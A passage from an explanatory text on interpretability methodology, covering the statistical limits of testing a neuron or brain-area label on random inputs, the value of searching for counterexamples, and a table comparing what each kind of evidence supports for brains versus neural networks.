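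The inputs in a test can also always be too narrow. If a researcher runs n random texts through a network and finds no exception to a label, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no exceptions in about 5% of such tests. With a million texts, the limit is about three in a million, so a billion similar texts could still produce about 3,000 exceptions. The calculation doesn't cover other kinds of text, so a label tested on English encyclopaedia articles may fail on computer code.

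Looking for exceptions is usually more efficient than adding more random texts. A researcher can search a large, varied collection for inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the label, and for inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit. Because the unit's activation is measured exactly, one clear exception proves that the label is incomplete, whereas one unexpected response in a brain scanner may be noise.

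### Judging a claim

The same kind of evidence can support different claims about a brain and a network. The table assumes that the researchers fixed the label before the test and compared the result with chance.

| Evidence offered | What it supports for a brain | What it supports for a network | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase fits the top-ranked inputs | A hypothesis about the fitted model | A hypothesis about the unit | A test on new inputs |
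| New inputs that fit the phrase raise the module's output | The phrase describes part of what raises the fitted model's or twin's output | The phrase describes part of what activates the unit | Closely related inputs for both, and a new recording for a brain |
| A second model or labelling method gives the same phrase | The phrase is less likely to be a quirk of one encoding model | The phrase is less likely to be a quirk of one labelling method | Evidence that the two don't share the same error |
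| Inputs that fit the phrase raise the response in a new recording | Those inputs raise the recorded signal in the people or animals tested | Nothing new, because running the unit already measures it | Closely related inputs, enough repeats for each label, and more people or animals |
| Removing the concept lowers the measured response, and related concepts don't raise it as much | The concept matters more than the alternatives tested | The same, without measurement noise | Alternatives that nobody tested |
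| Changing the target's activity has the effect that the phrase predicts | The area contributes to that effect (GCT can't provide this evidence, but brain stimulation might) | The unit contributes to that output for the inputs tested | Other inputs, and other areas or units that do the same job |
| A large search finds no exceptions | Exceptions are probably uncommon, but noise could hide them | Exceptions are rare in the kind of input searched | Other kinds of input |
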